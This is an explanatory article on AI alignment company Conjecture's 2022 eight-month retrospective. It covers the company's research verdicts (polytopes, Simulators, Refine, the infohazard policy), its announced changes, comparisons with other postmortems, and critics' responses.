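# Conjecture's November 2022 retrospective on its first eight months

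## Conjecture's first eight months and its verdict on each project

Conjecture is a London company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. On 23 November 2022, its three founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, and their colleague Chris Scammell published *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and discuss their work. They assessed the company's projects one at a time, judged nearly all of them inadequate, and described what would change. Their main admission was that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

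Conjecture reported that its research had produced no new method for making neural networks more interpretable. The research had also not solved outer alignment, the task of giving a system the right objective, or inner alignment, the task of making sure that training produces a system that pursues that objective. The company's attempts to coordinate with others had not slowed the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety work.

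### Founders, money and dates

Leahy, Black and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on Conjecture, created by Pablo, describes EleutherAI as a decentralised collective of volunteers who build large language models and release them openly. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), by two anonymous critics, suggests that frustration with this loose organisation helped drive the founders to start a company. Similarly, Conjecture's policy on secrecy gives the need for coordinated organisations as a major reason for founding a company instead of just supplying EleutherAI with more computing power. Alfour, by contrast, had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that did core development on the cryptocurrency Tezos. Plural, an investor in Conjecture, lists Leahy as chief executive, Alfour as chief operating officer and Black as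 chief technology officer.

Conjecture was a for-profit company that planned to sell products. In its launch announcement of 8 April 2022, it explained that a company with products could raise money quickly, stay free to expand its alignment research, and choose investors who supported its mission. The founders kept complete control. Ethan Perez questioned this plan in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a question-and-answer thread that the early employee Adam Shimi opened on 9 April. Perez pointed out that donors from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and pays for much alignment research) seemed to have plenty to give. He added that products cost a lot to build and might speed up the race between AI companies.

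Leahy answered that these donors had set more hurdles and attached more conditions than the venture capitalists he had met, and had shown little interest in giving a roughly eight-digit sum to an unproven team with unusual ideas. He said the strategy would change if charitable funders offered $200 million a year. As for the race, he thought existing capabilities left so much room for new products that Conjecture would not need to push the frontier. In five years he wanted to be able to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each working on its own research bet.

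The investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; Daniel Gross; Arthur Breitman; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than two weeks before the retrospective came out. The retrospective's one mention of "recent events" in alignment funding presumably refers to that collapse. The anonymous critics put total funding for 2022 at roughly $10 million, most of it commercial investment, which is consistent with the eight-figure sum Leahy had been seeking. They believed that venture capitalists owned about a third of the company and that the founders held most of the votes.

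Leahy and colleagues say Conjecture started in March 2022, with three founders and five early employees. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* gives late 2021 and a team of four. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture: 2 Years*, remembered "a chaotic group of 7". Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as the start, since Leahy said in April 2022 that the company had been "in the making" for close to a year. The differences are small, but they affect how much output one should expect. Even *Critiques* dates the first research agenda to March 2022, so eight months seems a fair description of the research period, if not of the company's age.

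### The standard

Conjecture begins its assessment by warning that effort is easily mistaken for progress. Many of its staff had never worked so hard in their lives, but "reality does not grade on a curve". Conjecture judged the work by its effect on p(doom), the field's shorthand for the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and concluded that it had fallen short. This standard reflects Conjecture's expectation that powerful AI would arrive soon. If that is right, alignment research has to move significantly faster than ordinary science, because a result that would be respectable in a normal academic field might come too late to help.

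A project got no credit for being hard work, being popular, or doing better than other groups. It got only partial credit for useful preparation, which Conjecture called "instrumental". For interpretability, Conjecture made the standard more concrete with the idea of an affordance, which is something researchers can do after a result that they could not do before.

The affordance test is good because an outsider can apply it by asking what the new thing is. The p(doom) test is much harder to apply. Nobody knows how to measure how much a given paper changes that probability, and Conjecture did not try. In practice, it judged each project by whatever measure was readily available, such as whether experts found an idea helpful or whether other organisations copied a policy. It is also hard to think of an alignment group that would have passed in late 2022, so the failing grade is little help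 in comparing Conjecture with its peers, and Conjecture did not offer it as a comparison.

### The research

A small engineering team at Conjecture built the company's own infrastructure for running large language models and doing interpretability experiments on them. Leahy and colleagues thought it was comparable to the infrastructure at many large industry labs, and better in some areas. But they did not count it as progress on alignment, because it only helped the company do research and build products more efficiently.

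Conjecture's research began in three directions, which LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists as new ways of reasoning about large language models, scalable mechanistic interpretability, and the history and philosophy of alignment. The retrospective evaluates work that came out of each.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. The neuron is the natural part to start with, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to dog noses and metal poles ("and maybe boats"). Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists but also to words like "small" and "tired" and to some prepositions. Many researchers therefore study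 directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number can change the network's answer, even though the direction stays the same. When Black and colleagues did this with a picture of a cougar, the classification became "cheetah".

Their alternative starts from the fact that many artificial neurons behave like switches. Below a threshold the neuron outputs zero, and above it the output rises in a straight line. Each first-layer neuron divides the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. Thousands of neurons over several layers divide it into an enormous number of flat-sided regions, called polytopes. Within a region no neuron switches on or off, so the whole network is a single affine transformation there, which means it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. Each region is identified by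 a "spline code", a string with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Two regions that share a boundary differ in one digit, so the network usually treats inputs from them in nearly the same way. They proposed that a meaning corresponds to a group of neighbouring regions.

Black and colleagues drew three predictions from this:

- **Small regions should have a single meaning, even where a neuron or a direction has several.** They grouped nearby activations in the image classifier and in GPT2-small with a clustering algorithm. Most groups did have one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. Grouping the spline codes worked too.
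- **Boundaries should lie more thickly between things of different kinds.** They counted the digits in which two spline codes differ and divided by the distance between the activations. Pairs of images from different classes did have more boundaries per unit of distance than pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, it grew in later layers, and it was absent in an untrained network.
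- **When one scales an activation up or down, the classification should change where boundaries are dense.** This half failed. There was a dense shell of boundaries on the way down towards zero, but on the way up the classification often changed in places with few boundaries.

The first result is weaker than it sounds. By the paper's own argument, any small enough region should have a single meaning, because networks respond similarly to similar inputs. A standard method for extracting directions also found ones that largely had a single meaning, which gives some support to the older view.

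The retrospective grants that the work offered a new perspective, but on the affordance test it finds no clear implications for how to interpret networks better and concludes that the "current, practical utility of polytopes is negligible". It is hard to disagree, and the paper had already come close to saying so. The researchers wrote that they were not sure the gains were worth the costs. They could identify regions with roughly similar meanings, but they could not break those meanings down into features that one can understand separately. The formal version of the paper came out on 22 November 2022, one day before the retrospective, and Black, Alfour and Leahy co-wrote both, so the verdict was not a reaction to a later failure. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists a "Black et al. 2022", almost certainly this paper, among its evidence that networks contain curved geometric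 structure, but that citation doesn't give the work a practical use.

A second interpretability post, on how interpretability methods might fail, got a shorter verdict: it addressed conceptual problems, not technical ones.

The Simulators post was the company's best-known piece of writing. It appeared in September 2022 under the name janus, a pseudonym that two people shared, and it concerned models like GPT, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the post by contrast with three older pictures of AI: an agent that pursues a goal on its own, a genie that follows orders, and an oracle that answers questions. Janus argues that a GPT-like model is instead a simulator. Given the start of a text, it continues as some process that might have produced that text would, and the process could be a careful scientist,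 a fictional villain, or something with no goals at all. On this view, the villain's aims do not belong to the model, much as a wolf's aims do not belong to the laws of physics. A user can have the same model write both sides of a quarrel. If that is right, asking what GPT "wants" is asking about the wrong thing, and much of alignment theory, which started from goal-seeking agents, needs some adapting before it applies to these models.

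Leahy and colleagues called the post popular and hoped it had sharpened people's intuitions. But experienced alignment researchers, who already had deep intuitions about such models, did not find the framing helpful. The anonymous critics, who are hard on most of Conjecture's output, similarly say that the idea helped newcomers but that most researchers working on aligning language models already thought along those lines. The retrospective does not name or count the experienced researchers, so outsiders cannot check this verdict as they can the one on polytopes. The verdict may also be a little harsh. Newcomers with a better picture of language models might go on to do better work, but that benefit is slow and indirect, and it counts for little under the standard.

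The third direction became the work of an epistemology team under Shimi. Epistemology is the study of knowledge, and the team asked how a young field with few settled methods can find out what it needs to know, partly by looking at how other sciences did so. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi described the team's task as working out how to tackle alignment, why it is hard and how to deal with the difficulties. The team's posts covered why alignment is hard, why the field needs many different approaches, and how to make epistemology useful. Leahy and colleagues gave the team full credit for taking on questions that few others touched, but discounted this because "comparison is irrelevant". They judged that the work had mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than "cut" it, their word for making real headway. Yet a day later Shimi called the same work far more fundamental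 and neglected than training new researchers. The two judgements are compatible, since a question can be worth pursuing long before anyone has answered it, and the poor grade in the retrospective did not indicate that the company meant to drop the project.

### The incubator, the secrecy policy and operations

Refine was Conjecture's incubator for independent researchers. Shimi thought that existing programmes mostly apprenticed newcomers to people with established research directions, and he wanted to produce researchers with radically different agendas. The pilot ran from August to October 2022 and gave its five participants a stipend, travel and housing. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, paid for the pilot. Shimi planned two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and the theory of alignment, then ten weeks of generating ideas, writing them up and getting feedback.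 Conjecture judged in the retrospective that Refine was better at bringing people into the field than at producing research, and that it fell short of its goal of creating new agendas.

The infohazard policy was a different sort of project, aimed at how organisations behave. Conjecture uses "infohazard" to mean information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. A lab that studies large models can accidentally discover ways to make them stronger, so in July 2022 Conjecture published its binding rules for keeping such findings secret. Part of the case for having rules was that a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If 30 people each keep a secret with probability 0.95, the probability that they all keep it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Even at 0.99, it is only about 74%.

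Under the policy, every project is secret (open to named individuals), private (open to certain groups) or public. A private project can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. An intentional leak means immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders. Leahy, the chief executive, has access to everything as "infohazard coordinator". *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argues that if only he has this access, staff will find it hard to judge the company's strategy or notice that it is doing harm.

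Conjecture published the rules to hold itself accountable, to make it easier for organisations to trust each other with sensitive work, and to start a conversation that would lead to better policies. It judged the rules' influence to be poor. Many people had expressed support, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Meanwhile, companies kept releasing more capable systems. Leahy and colleagues give no verdict on the first aim, accountability. They do not discuss whether the rules had worked inside the company, whether anything had leaked, or how much research time the secrecy had taken up, all of which a lab considering the policy would want to know.

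Operations received the most favourable verdict. By November 2022 Conjecture's administration was stable enough to support other groups through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation lets a project use its legal and financial infrastructure. It sponsored the London cohort of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, and ARENA, which trains people in the engineering side of alignment research. Conjecture called this a "bright spot" and saw serious interest in building up the London scene, but added that growing the field is not direct progress on the problem. The anonymous critics also expected these programmes to do good overall. However, they worried that participants might hesitate to criticise the company that sponsored them, and advised both programmes to find a more neutral sponsor.

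## The mistakes and changes it listed, compared with other postmortems

Leahy and colleagues graded Conjecture's projects and also listed what they thought the company had done wrong. Most of the mistakes concerned how it had spent its time. They announced a change for each mistake, and several were already under way.

### Polish and speed

The interpretability team put the polytope paper through many rounds of feedback and polishing, and Leahy and colleagues thought it could have come out sooner. They had a similar complaint about the Simulators post, which took months of work and led to one main output. They would have preferred short sprints, each meant to find new evidence or settle a crux, a point on which a disagreement between researchers depends.

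Conjecture therefore moved from "deep dives" to "much faster OODA loops". The term comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied air combat, and stands for observe, orient (work out what the situation means), decide, act. Pilots repeat this cycle, and the one who completes it faster has the advantage. In research, this means running a small experiment, asking what the result changes, and choosing the next experiment accordingly, so that a bad idea takes up weeks instead of half a year.

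As evidence that this worked, Leahy and colleagues reported that the interpretability team had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. Even if learning could be measured, this would be a poor comparison, because the company was also hiring people and building the software for the experiments during the first six months, so the team would probably have sped up anyway. But Leahy and colleagues also promised to publish several new results within a month or so, which readers could check.

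The second mistake was paying too much attention to legibility, meaning how easily outsiders, especially funders, can understand and assess research. Leahy and colleagues wrote that the company had overestimated how much legible research would help it raise money, so it spent "a few months" tailoring its work to funders. It had also focused on legibility because it was afraid of embarrassing itself, which they called "a bad policy". They said Conjecture would publish faster from then on, and that some of what it published would be imperfect or even stupid. Interpretability researchers had also told the company that a lot of useful knowledge was in short experiments that nobody wrote up.

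It is unclear how this fits with the company's secrecy. Conjecture's launch announcement (2022) described its publication model as non-disclosure by default, with an internal review of everything it shared. Leahy and colleagues wrote that dangerous findings would stay secret under the infohazard policy, but did not say whether the review would get quicker. If a rough note has to pass the same review as a finished paper, the review could easily become the slowest step.

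### Funders and products

Raising money had taken much longer than expected because Conjecture had given priority to "canonical alignment funders", presumably the established charitable ones. This work took senior staff away from research and running the company. The admission is a little odd, since Leahy had complained about these donors in April. Leahy and colleagues do not explain why the company kept approaching them, or report how much it asked for or received. The company's anonymous critics later wrote that a funding round aimed at such donors had largely failed.

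Leahy and colleagues thought Conjecture should have built products earlier and focused more on venture capital. The company had started a product team and was setting up "Lemma Labs" as a separately branded product arm. It planned to build many demos quickly, test them with an outside community, and see which ones people got excited about. Leahy and colleagues said the products must not take resources away from research, and that Conjecture would not push past the state of the art to make them.

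Conjecture had venture capital and product plans from the start, so this was a change of emphasis more than of direction. The company no longer expected charitable money to pay for research on the scale it wanted.

It is unclear how much of this was a lesson from the eight months and how much was a reaction to the news. Leahy and colleagues wrote that alignment funding was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", probably meaning the FTX collapse, which was then less than two weeks old. On their account, the argument for venture capital did not depend on those events. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have drawn the same conclusion a month earlier.

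### Coordination and the single agenda

The founders had set up Conjecture to do technical research, and at first they doubted that coordination with other organisations could achieve much. By November they had changed their minds and made it a line of work, aiming to speed up alignment relative to AI capabilities. They gave three reasons. Other alignment labs had turned out to be keen to cooperate, and had invited Conjecture to workshops and commented on its research. Alignment researchers argued in good faith and changed their views, so public debates might shift what people worked on. Many people deep in machine learning had never heard a strong technical argument for worrying about alignment, so repeated conversations might persuade some of them. Leahy and colleagues warned that these conversations could also make someone more enthusiastic about capabilities.

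All of this is evidence that people were willing to talk. But many people praised Conjecture's infohazard policy and hardly anyone copied it, which suggests that willingness to talk is weak evidence of willingness to act. So the change of mind is a reasonable bet, but the reasons given for it are weaker than they look.

The last change was to the research agenda. Conjecture had started with a portfolio of separate bets and would now focus on "a unifying agenda for the time being". Leahy and colleagues wrote that limited funding had forced the choice. They still believed that a larger set of bets gave the best chance of success, and did not present the portfolio as a mistake. The company's hiring call, published the same day, still referred to "diversifying research directions".

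It is also unclear how narrow the new agenda was. Leahy and colleagues were drafting a post on how mechanistic interpretability, understanding language models, epistemology and building research tools would fit together. The first three are more or less the directions the company had announced in April, so on paper the plan was to connect the existing projects without dropping any. Leahy and colleagues attributed the eight disappointing months to running each project too slowly. They never really considered another possible explanation, that the company had tried too many things at once.

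### Missing figures

The retrospective lists no mistakes in hiring, and it gives growth as one reason Conjecture was "much stronger as an organization" than in March. It gives the size of the original team and the number of open roles, which was at least nine and larger than that team, but not how many people worked there in November. Outside critics later said the company had grown too fast, and the retrospective has no figures that could answer them.

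Leahy and colleagues also gave no budget for the company or for any project, which makes their verdicts harder to assess. A paper with no practical use is a much bigger failure if it took a whole team most of the year than if two people wrote it in three months. They offered only loose estimates of time, such as the "months" spent on Simulators and the "few months" spent on legibility, and these periods may well overlap.

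Conjecture said its biggest lesson was that it had "to optimize even harder" and keep adjusting to the evidence. It is hard to think of results that would not have supported that lesson.

### Refine, scored

A day later, Conjecture published Adam Shimi's postmortem of Refine, its incubator. Shimi also identified a "lack of optimization", but he was far more specific about what the programme had been for and where it had fallen short.

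Shimi began with the target, which was to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own. He then assessed the five participants against it and scored the result 0 out of 5. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in growing the field, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

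He traced the failure to three places:

- **Recruitment.** Shimi had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping online community interested in reasoning and AI risk), and so drew a fairly uniform crowd. There was no way, he thought, that he would end up with a linguist or a sociologist.
- **Selection.** A researcher who is to work independently straight after the programme has to want to start at once, tolerate the hardships of working alone, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits, but each of them needed to improve on at least one.
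- **The programme.** The sessions consisted mostly of discussing a couple of Shimi's own frameworks and giving feedback on ideas. He would now begin with explicit exercises, a tour of existing research, and an early effort to poke holes in models of the problem.

Finally, Shimi questioned the goal of training people to find new directions. He thought it left the next generation with the hard question of what solving alignment requires. That might be sensible with decades to spare, or for someone with no ideas of his own, but Shimi expected to have less time and had a plan, which was his epistemology team's work. He also thought that he was worse at growing the field than nearly everyone he knew who did it, and that SERI MATS was doing it well, so there would be no second cohort.

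More than a year later, someone who had talked to Shimi about the programme objected online that the measure was too harsh, because even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a truly new direction and would usually succeed by producing a variation on an existing approach. By that looser standard, Refine had perhaps two successes. Another commenter suggested asking established researchers whether each person was well on the way to something new and promising. Both thought three months was too short.

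The arithmetic supports the objection. If each participant had a one-in-ten chance of arriving at a radically new agenda, which seems generous for three months' work, a cohort of five would produce none 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At one in five, it would still produce none about a third of the time. So the result rules out a very high success rate but little else, and it cannot confirm that recruitment, selection or the programme was at fault. When a reader asked for statistics on similar programmes, which would have allowed a comparison, Shimi knew of none.

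Shimi also judged his own programme. Before it started, five established researchers had agreed to evaluate the work of at least a few participants, but he did not report their verdicts. He mentioned that several alignment researchers had praised the participants' understanding of the problem, and admitted in a footnote that there had been negative feedback too. Like the company's retrospective, his postmortem gives no costs.

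Still, the objection was possible only because Shimi had written down the target and the count. Someone who prefers another measure can rescore his five outcomes.

### The polytope project in four parts

The EA Forum defines a postmortem as a reflection on what went well, what didn't, and the cause of any failures, possibly with a view on whether to run similar projects again. Shimi covered all of this and also stated a target first. Together these give a test with four parts, which are target, result, cause and decision. The polytope paper is a fair project to test because Leahy and colleagues gave it one of their more detailed assessments.

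| Part | What Leahy and colleagues wrote | What is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Target | To understand polysemanticity better | What would have counted as success, and by when |
| Result | A new perspective, less polysemanticity in polytopes, negligible practical use | Which new affordance the team had hoped for |
| Cause | Too much time on feedback and polish | Why the finished work had no practical use |
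| Decision | Faster research cycles for all teams | Whether work on polytopes would continue |

The blank under "cause" is the most serious. Too much polish explains why the paper was late but not why it was of no practical use, since the same results would have been just as hard to apply if the team had published them three months earlier. Polytopes may be the wrong unit, which would be a reason to stop. Or they may be the right one and the team lacked a way to break a region's meaning down into simpler features, which would be a reason to carry on. Leahy and colleagues say only that there is "a chance" the research will lead to something.

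The retrospective uses the affordance test to judge finished work, and there is no sign that the team had adopted it beforehand. The closest thing to an earlier target is in the launch announcement, which said Conjecture wanted interpretability research to provide tools for putting alignment proposals into practice, insights that would restate conceptual problems in concrete terms, and methods that would scale to models with many billions of parameters. By these standards, the project produced no tools and arguably some insight. Its language-model experiments used small versions of GPT-2, with well under half a billion parameters, so whether its methods would scale remained an open question. This assessment is more informative than "negligible", and Conjecture could have reached it from what it had already published.

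### AFFINE and Arbital

AFFINE was a month-long seminar on alignment theory, held in the Czech countryside in spring 2026 with thirty participants. Its organisers wanted people to think about the whole problem without worrying about output. In their retrospective, they conceded that success at this could not be measured, "though we believe that we ultimately got there". They reported survey scores, including averages of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly participants would recommend the seminar and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the problem, but insisted that the numbers didn't matter. They admitted that they had "messed up a bunch" but gave little detail on how. They were more specific about changes, listing a clearer mission from the start, a curriculum that opens with the hard problems, and fewer scheduled sessions.

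Refine shows why participants' ratings should be treated with caution. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi reported this but still gave the programme a zero, because people can enjoy and benefit from a programme that misses its target.

Readers can check AFFINE against a funding proposal from before the event, Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). In it, the organisers gave a budget of $179,520, or about $6,000 for each person who attended. They predicted that the month would probably yield no new research, and defined a disappointing failure as not producing people with a deep understanding of alignment. They also listed three goals, which were to produce people who can work on the problem, people who can explain it to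 governments, and people who can start organisations. The retrospective has a good deal on the first goal. Although the second was also a stated goal, the organisers at first considered it "a bit of a bug" that some participants wanted to do governance or public communication, and only later decided that it was a benefit. The retrospective has nothing on the third. However, the public version is a narrative that links to drier information elsewhere, and Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, a later funding request, mentions a more detailed version.

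Arbital was a for-profit website for explaining difficult ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, designed it, and a programmer named Alexei built it. Alexei wrote *Arbital postmortem* around the start of 2018, when he was closing the company. He told the story in order, starting with the first pitch in 2014, and stopped at each decision to say what he now thought of it. He warned that his memory for dates was poor, but his three main collaborators had reviewed the text.

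At its peak, the site had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom arrived through a redirect from an older guide by Yudkowsky. The team spent a long time tuning a system for personalised lesson sequences on a set of about 30 pages. It raised $300,000 from about nine investors in August 2016, around the time it realised that things were not going well. Alexei described the disagreement behind much of this. He wanted to show users a simple version early, while Yudkowsky thought users could not give useful feedback until the product was good.

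With that much detail, readers could test his explanation that nearly everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics and almost nobody wanted to write them. One person the team had asked to write replied that on a question-and-answer site you help a particular person and get thanked for it, while an Arbital page had no particular reader and depended on other pages that the writer hadn't checked. Another commenter, who had startup experience, listed assumptions that the team could have tested in days, for instance by asking people to write before building anything. This commenter also said that "any talk about money" was missing and could not find a business plan.

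Alexei could be frank more easily than Conjecture because he was shutting his company down and had no staff to recruit or investors to win over, although he still thought his last plan for the site was "very likely to work". Conjecture was hiring and turning to new investors when it published its retrospective, so revealing figures on staff, spending and failed fundraising would have been much more awkward.

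## How readers and critics judged the retrospective

The first responses were friendly. Three people commented on the Alignment Forum under the post by Leahy and colleagues: Ben Pace, whose San Francisco Bay Area offices the team had visited; the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda; and the alignment researcher Alex Flint. In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a much harsher assessment of the company, and Conjecture cited the retrospective in its defence.

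### The comments of November 2022

Pace liked that the company separated "we shipped things we like" from "we made progress on alignment". His main advice during the visit had been to publish its ideas so others could evaluate them, and he was glad it had done so. Overall, he called Conjecture his 88th-percentile outcome, meaning he had assigned an 87% probability to the company being less competent at alignment than it turned out to be. This ranking reflects his expectations as much as the work. He had worried that the research "would be much worse", so his pleasant surprise is compatible with the failing grade the company gave itself.

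He was less happy about the products, which he thought might be "the beginning of the end". He believed nobody should add to the hype about AI or prove how profitable it can be, and that a product line might need three to five years of focused effort before it clearly made money, with alignment neglected in the meantime. He could accept a product without AI branding, in a small market that Conjecture could own, that earned only what the research needed. But he admitted he didn't know what he would do in the company's place if the rich charitable funders weren't interested. The announced plan was far from what he described, not least because venture capital usually goes to companies that might become very large.

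Pace also thought, from the little he had seen, that Conjecture's attempts at coordination were "a bit misguided and harmful". His impression was that the company wanted everyone to be friends and was reassuring people that nobody would criticise them for possibly ending civilisation. He favoured respectful cooperation, but not if it required silence, especially from people who suspect that only they are in a position to speak the truth.

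Nanda couldn't comment on Conjecture's own efforts, but he disagreed with total frankness as an approach to coordination. He argued that many people do things he considers harmful or even extremely dangerous, for reasons that make sense from their perspective, and that being totally frank with them can make it impossible to work together. He gave the example of Leah Garces, who worked with chicken farmers to reduce factory farming and, he imagined, isn't always frank with them. He thought people should keep their own beliefs clear but need not express all of them.

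Nanda and Pace disagreed less than it seems. Nanda agreed that losing track of what you believe is corrosive, and he only wanted some people to take the cooperative role. Pace's strongest claim covers only those who have nobody else to speak for them, so how far it applies depends heavily on how many other groups were free to criticise the big AI companies in late 2022, which neither of them discussed. Pace's worry soon proved wrong as a prediction about Conjecture. By June 2023, in its reply printed in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the company was accusing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of building superintelligence because they wanted to, and calling for a ban.

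Nanda broadly agreed with Conjecture that none of its research had "cut at the hard core of alignment". Another reader asked for examples of work that had, which was a fair question because a standard is hard to use without an example that meets it.

Nanda was most enthusiastic about the promise to publish short, rough results. He thought interpretability was full of questions on which a day's work would produce something worth a blog post, and he wanted many more such posts to read and recommend. He had tried to lower his own bar for publishing but still mostly procrastinated. He also thought a company like Conjecture was well placed to publish unfinished work because most of its staff weren't aiming for academic careers. Academics have an incentive to keep such work private, because they may lose the paper and its career benefit if a partial result helps a rival publish first. That incentive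 may also explain why so much useful knowledge was going unpublished, which was one of Conjecture's reasons for the new policy.

### Short sprints and slow thinking

Flint was the only one of the three to question the change of method. He wrote that alignment research had been "a long slow slog" and that the people who had made real progress seemed to have done it by staring at the problem for a long time. He asked how Conjecture decided what to work on in each two-week sprint. Nobody from the company answered him on the Alignment Forum.

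This objection is serious because, if the missing insight takes a year of thought, a team that changes topic every two weeks will never have it, however much it learns along the way. Two of the posts published over the next couple of months give some idea of how far it applies.

In December 2022 the interpretability team posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Anthropic had recently found evidence that neural networks store more features (the separate things they represent) than they have dimensions to store them in. This is called superposition, and it is one explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The team wanted to pull the features apart again. It made artificial data from known features, twice as many as there were dimensions, with only a few active at a time. Then it trained a sparse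 autoencoder, a small network that has to reproduce its input while paying a penalty for the total activity of its hidden units:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the hidden units' activity)

The penalty pushes the network to represent each input with few units. The researchers thought the network might do this with the wrong features and still reproduce the data well. To their slight surprise, it recovered the true features as long as λ was neither too small nor too large, and the range that worked spanned almost a factor of ten. On a small language model the results were unclear, and the researchers could not tell whether they had found real features. They published anyway, warning that the post was "not intended to be a polished research product".

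Lee Sharkey, the post's lead author, later reviewed its impact. In 2023, a team he supervised and a team at Anthropic had used the method or something close to it. He thought the post had sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months, and that the outcome partly validated Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results". The wide range is appropriate because Anthropic's researchers described the interim reports as independent investigations of the same idea, so they might well have reached it at about the same time without Conjecture.

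Even so, this is a much better result than the polytope paper had produced. It doesn't refute Flint, though. Anthropic had already posed the question, and the technique goes back to 1990s work on sparse coding. Conjecture quickly showed that a very simple version of it might answer the new question. Short cycles seem well suited to that kind of work but are probably much worse for finding the question in the first place, which is what Flint was talking about.

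The company may have partly agreed with him. In January 2023, Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* presented fast iteration as an experiment that ran alongside "long and deep pieces of research". This was milder than the retrospective, which had announced a shift away from deep dives. The post catalogued statistics about the GPT-2 models, and its main finding was that their weights and activations nearly followed a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with some extreme outliers among the activations. Commenters soon disputed this. One found that an exponential decay fitted some of the curves well and a Gaussian didn't, and called the headlines misleading. Another pointed out that the post contained no specific evidence for the Gaussian claim. A reader who asked for the code was told that it was too entangled with the company's internal systems to be worth separating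 out. Publishing quickly had led to quick correction, as Conjecture had hoped in the retrospective, but outsiders could not rerun the analysis to settle the dispute.

### The critique of June 2023

The two critics posted under the shared name Omega. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, they credited Conjecture with acknowledging a number of mistakes in the retrospective, but pointed to several other problems it had not discussed, such as a lack of rigour.

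The critics looked at three outputs that the company's leaders had been excited about in 2022: the Simulators post, the polytope work and the infohazard policy. They thought the policy was a fairly standard way of keeping projects separate, similar to what hedge funds do, and did not demonstrate research ability. They thought the other two had unclear hypotheses and little empirical evidence, which appeared to be cherry-picked. Readers could not tell how strongly the researchers believed each claim. The critics rated two papers by Redwood Research, an alignment lab with similar funding, as more novel and more rigorous.

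Some readers shared the complaint about rigour. One, who had known some of the founders since the early days of EleutherAI, wrote that Conjecture's public research gave little basis for recommending the company. He named the polytope post as one of the few that met his expectations, but thought Simulators was still not technical enough after an extra year of development. Another reader called Simulators the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. The critics were not always rigorous either. They wrote that Simulators ends by suggesting that a system which adopts the persona of a superintelligent AI will simply be superintelligent, but a commenter replied that the post doesn't end that way or make the claim anywhere.

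The critics also alleged, based partly on confidential sources, that Leahy and the company had misrepresented themselves to funders and governments. Conjecture objected that it could not answer properly because details were obscured.

### Too much polish or too little

The critics disagreed with Leahy and colleagues that Conjecture had "overinvested in legibility and polish". They found many of the company's posts difficult to understand and evaluate, and thought its bar for publishing was too low.

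Conjecture and its critics may have disagreed partly because they were judging different sets of posts. The retrospective covered work up to November 2022, while the critics were writing after half a year of deliberately rough publications. But this can't be the full explanation, because the critics made the same complaint about Simulators and polytopes, the two projects that Conjecture thought it had polished for too long.

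The rest of the contradiction disappears once we see that Conjecture was reporting how many months it spent on its posts, while the critics were reporting how clear they found them. A team can revise a post through many rounds of feedback, improve the figures and answer objections, and still not say which claims it has tested and which it merely finds plausible. Some of the effort was also for funders, and a post that helps a funder see why a topic matters may not help a researcher check the argument.

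The two diagnoses lead to different remedies, however. Conjecture decided to publish sooner, which makes sense if the problem was too much effort. But if the effort went into the wrong things, publishing sooner saves time and leaves the posts as hard to evaluate as before. The critics recommended internal peer review, which would have slowed the company down again. They also suggested stating a confidence level for each claim and whether it rests on a conceptual argument, a theoretical result or an experiment. That takes minutes, and it matters more for a rough post than for a finished paper.

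The sparse autoencoder report was a rough post, but it stated its uncertainty clearly. It described "very weak, tentative evidence" for more than 100,000 features in a model with only 256 dimensions, and warned that the figure was not at all certain. Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings.

### Growing before the results

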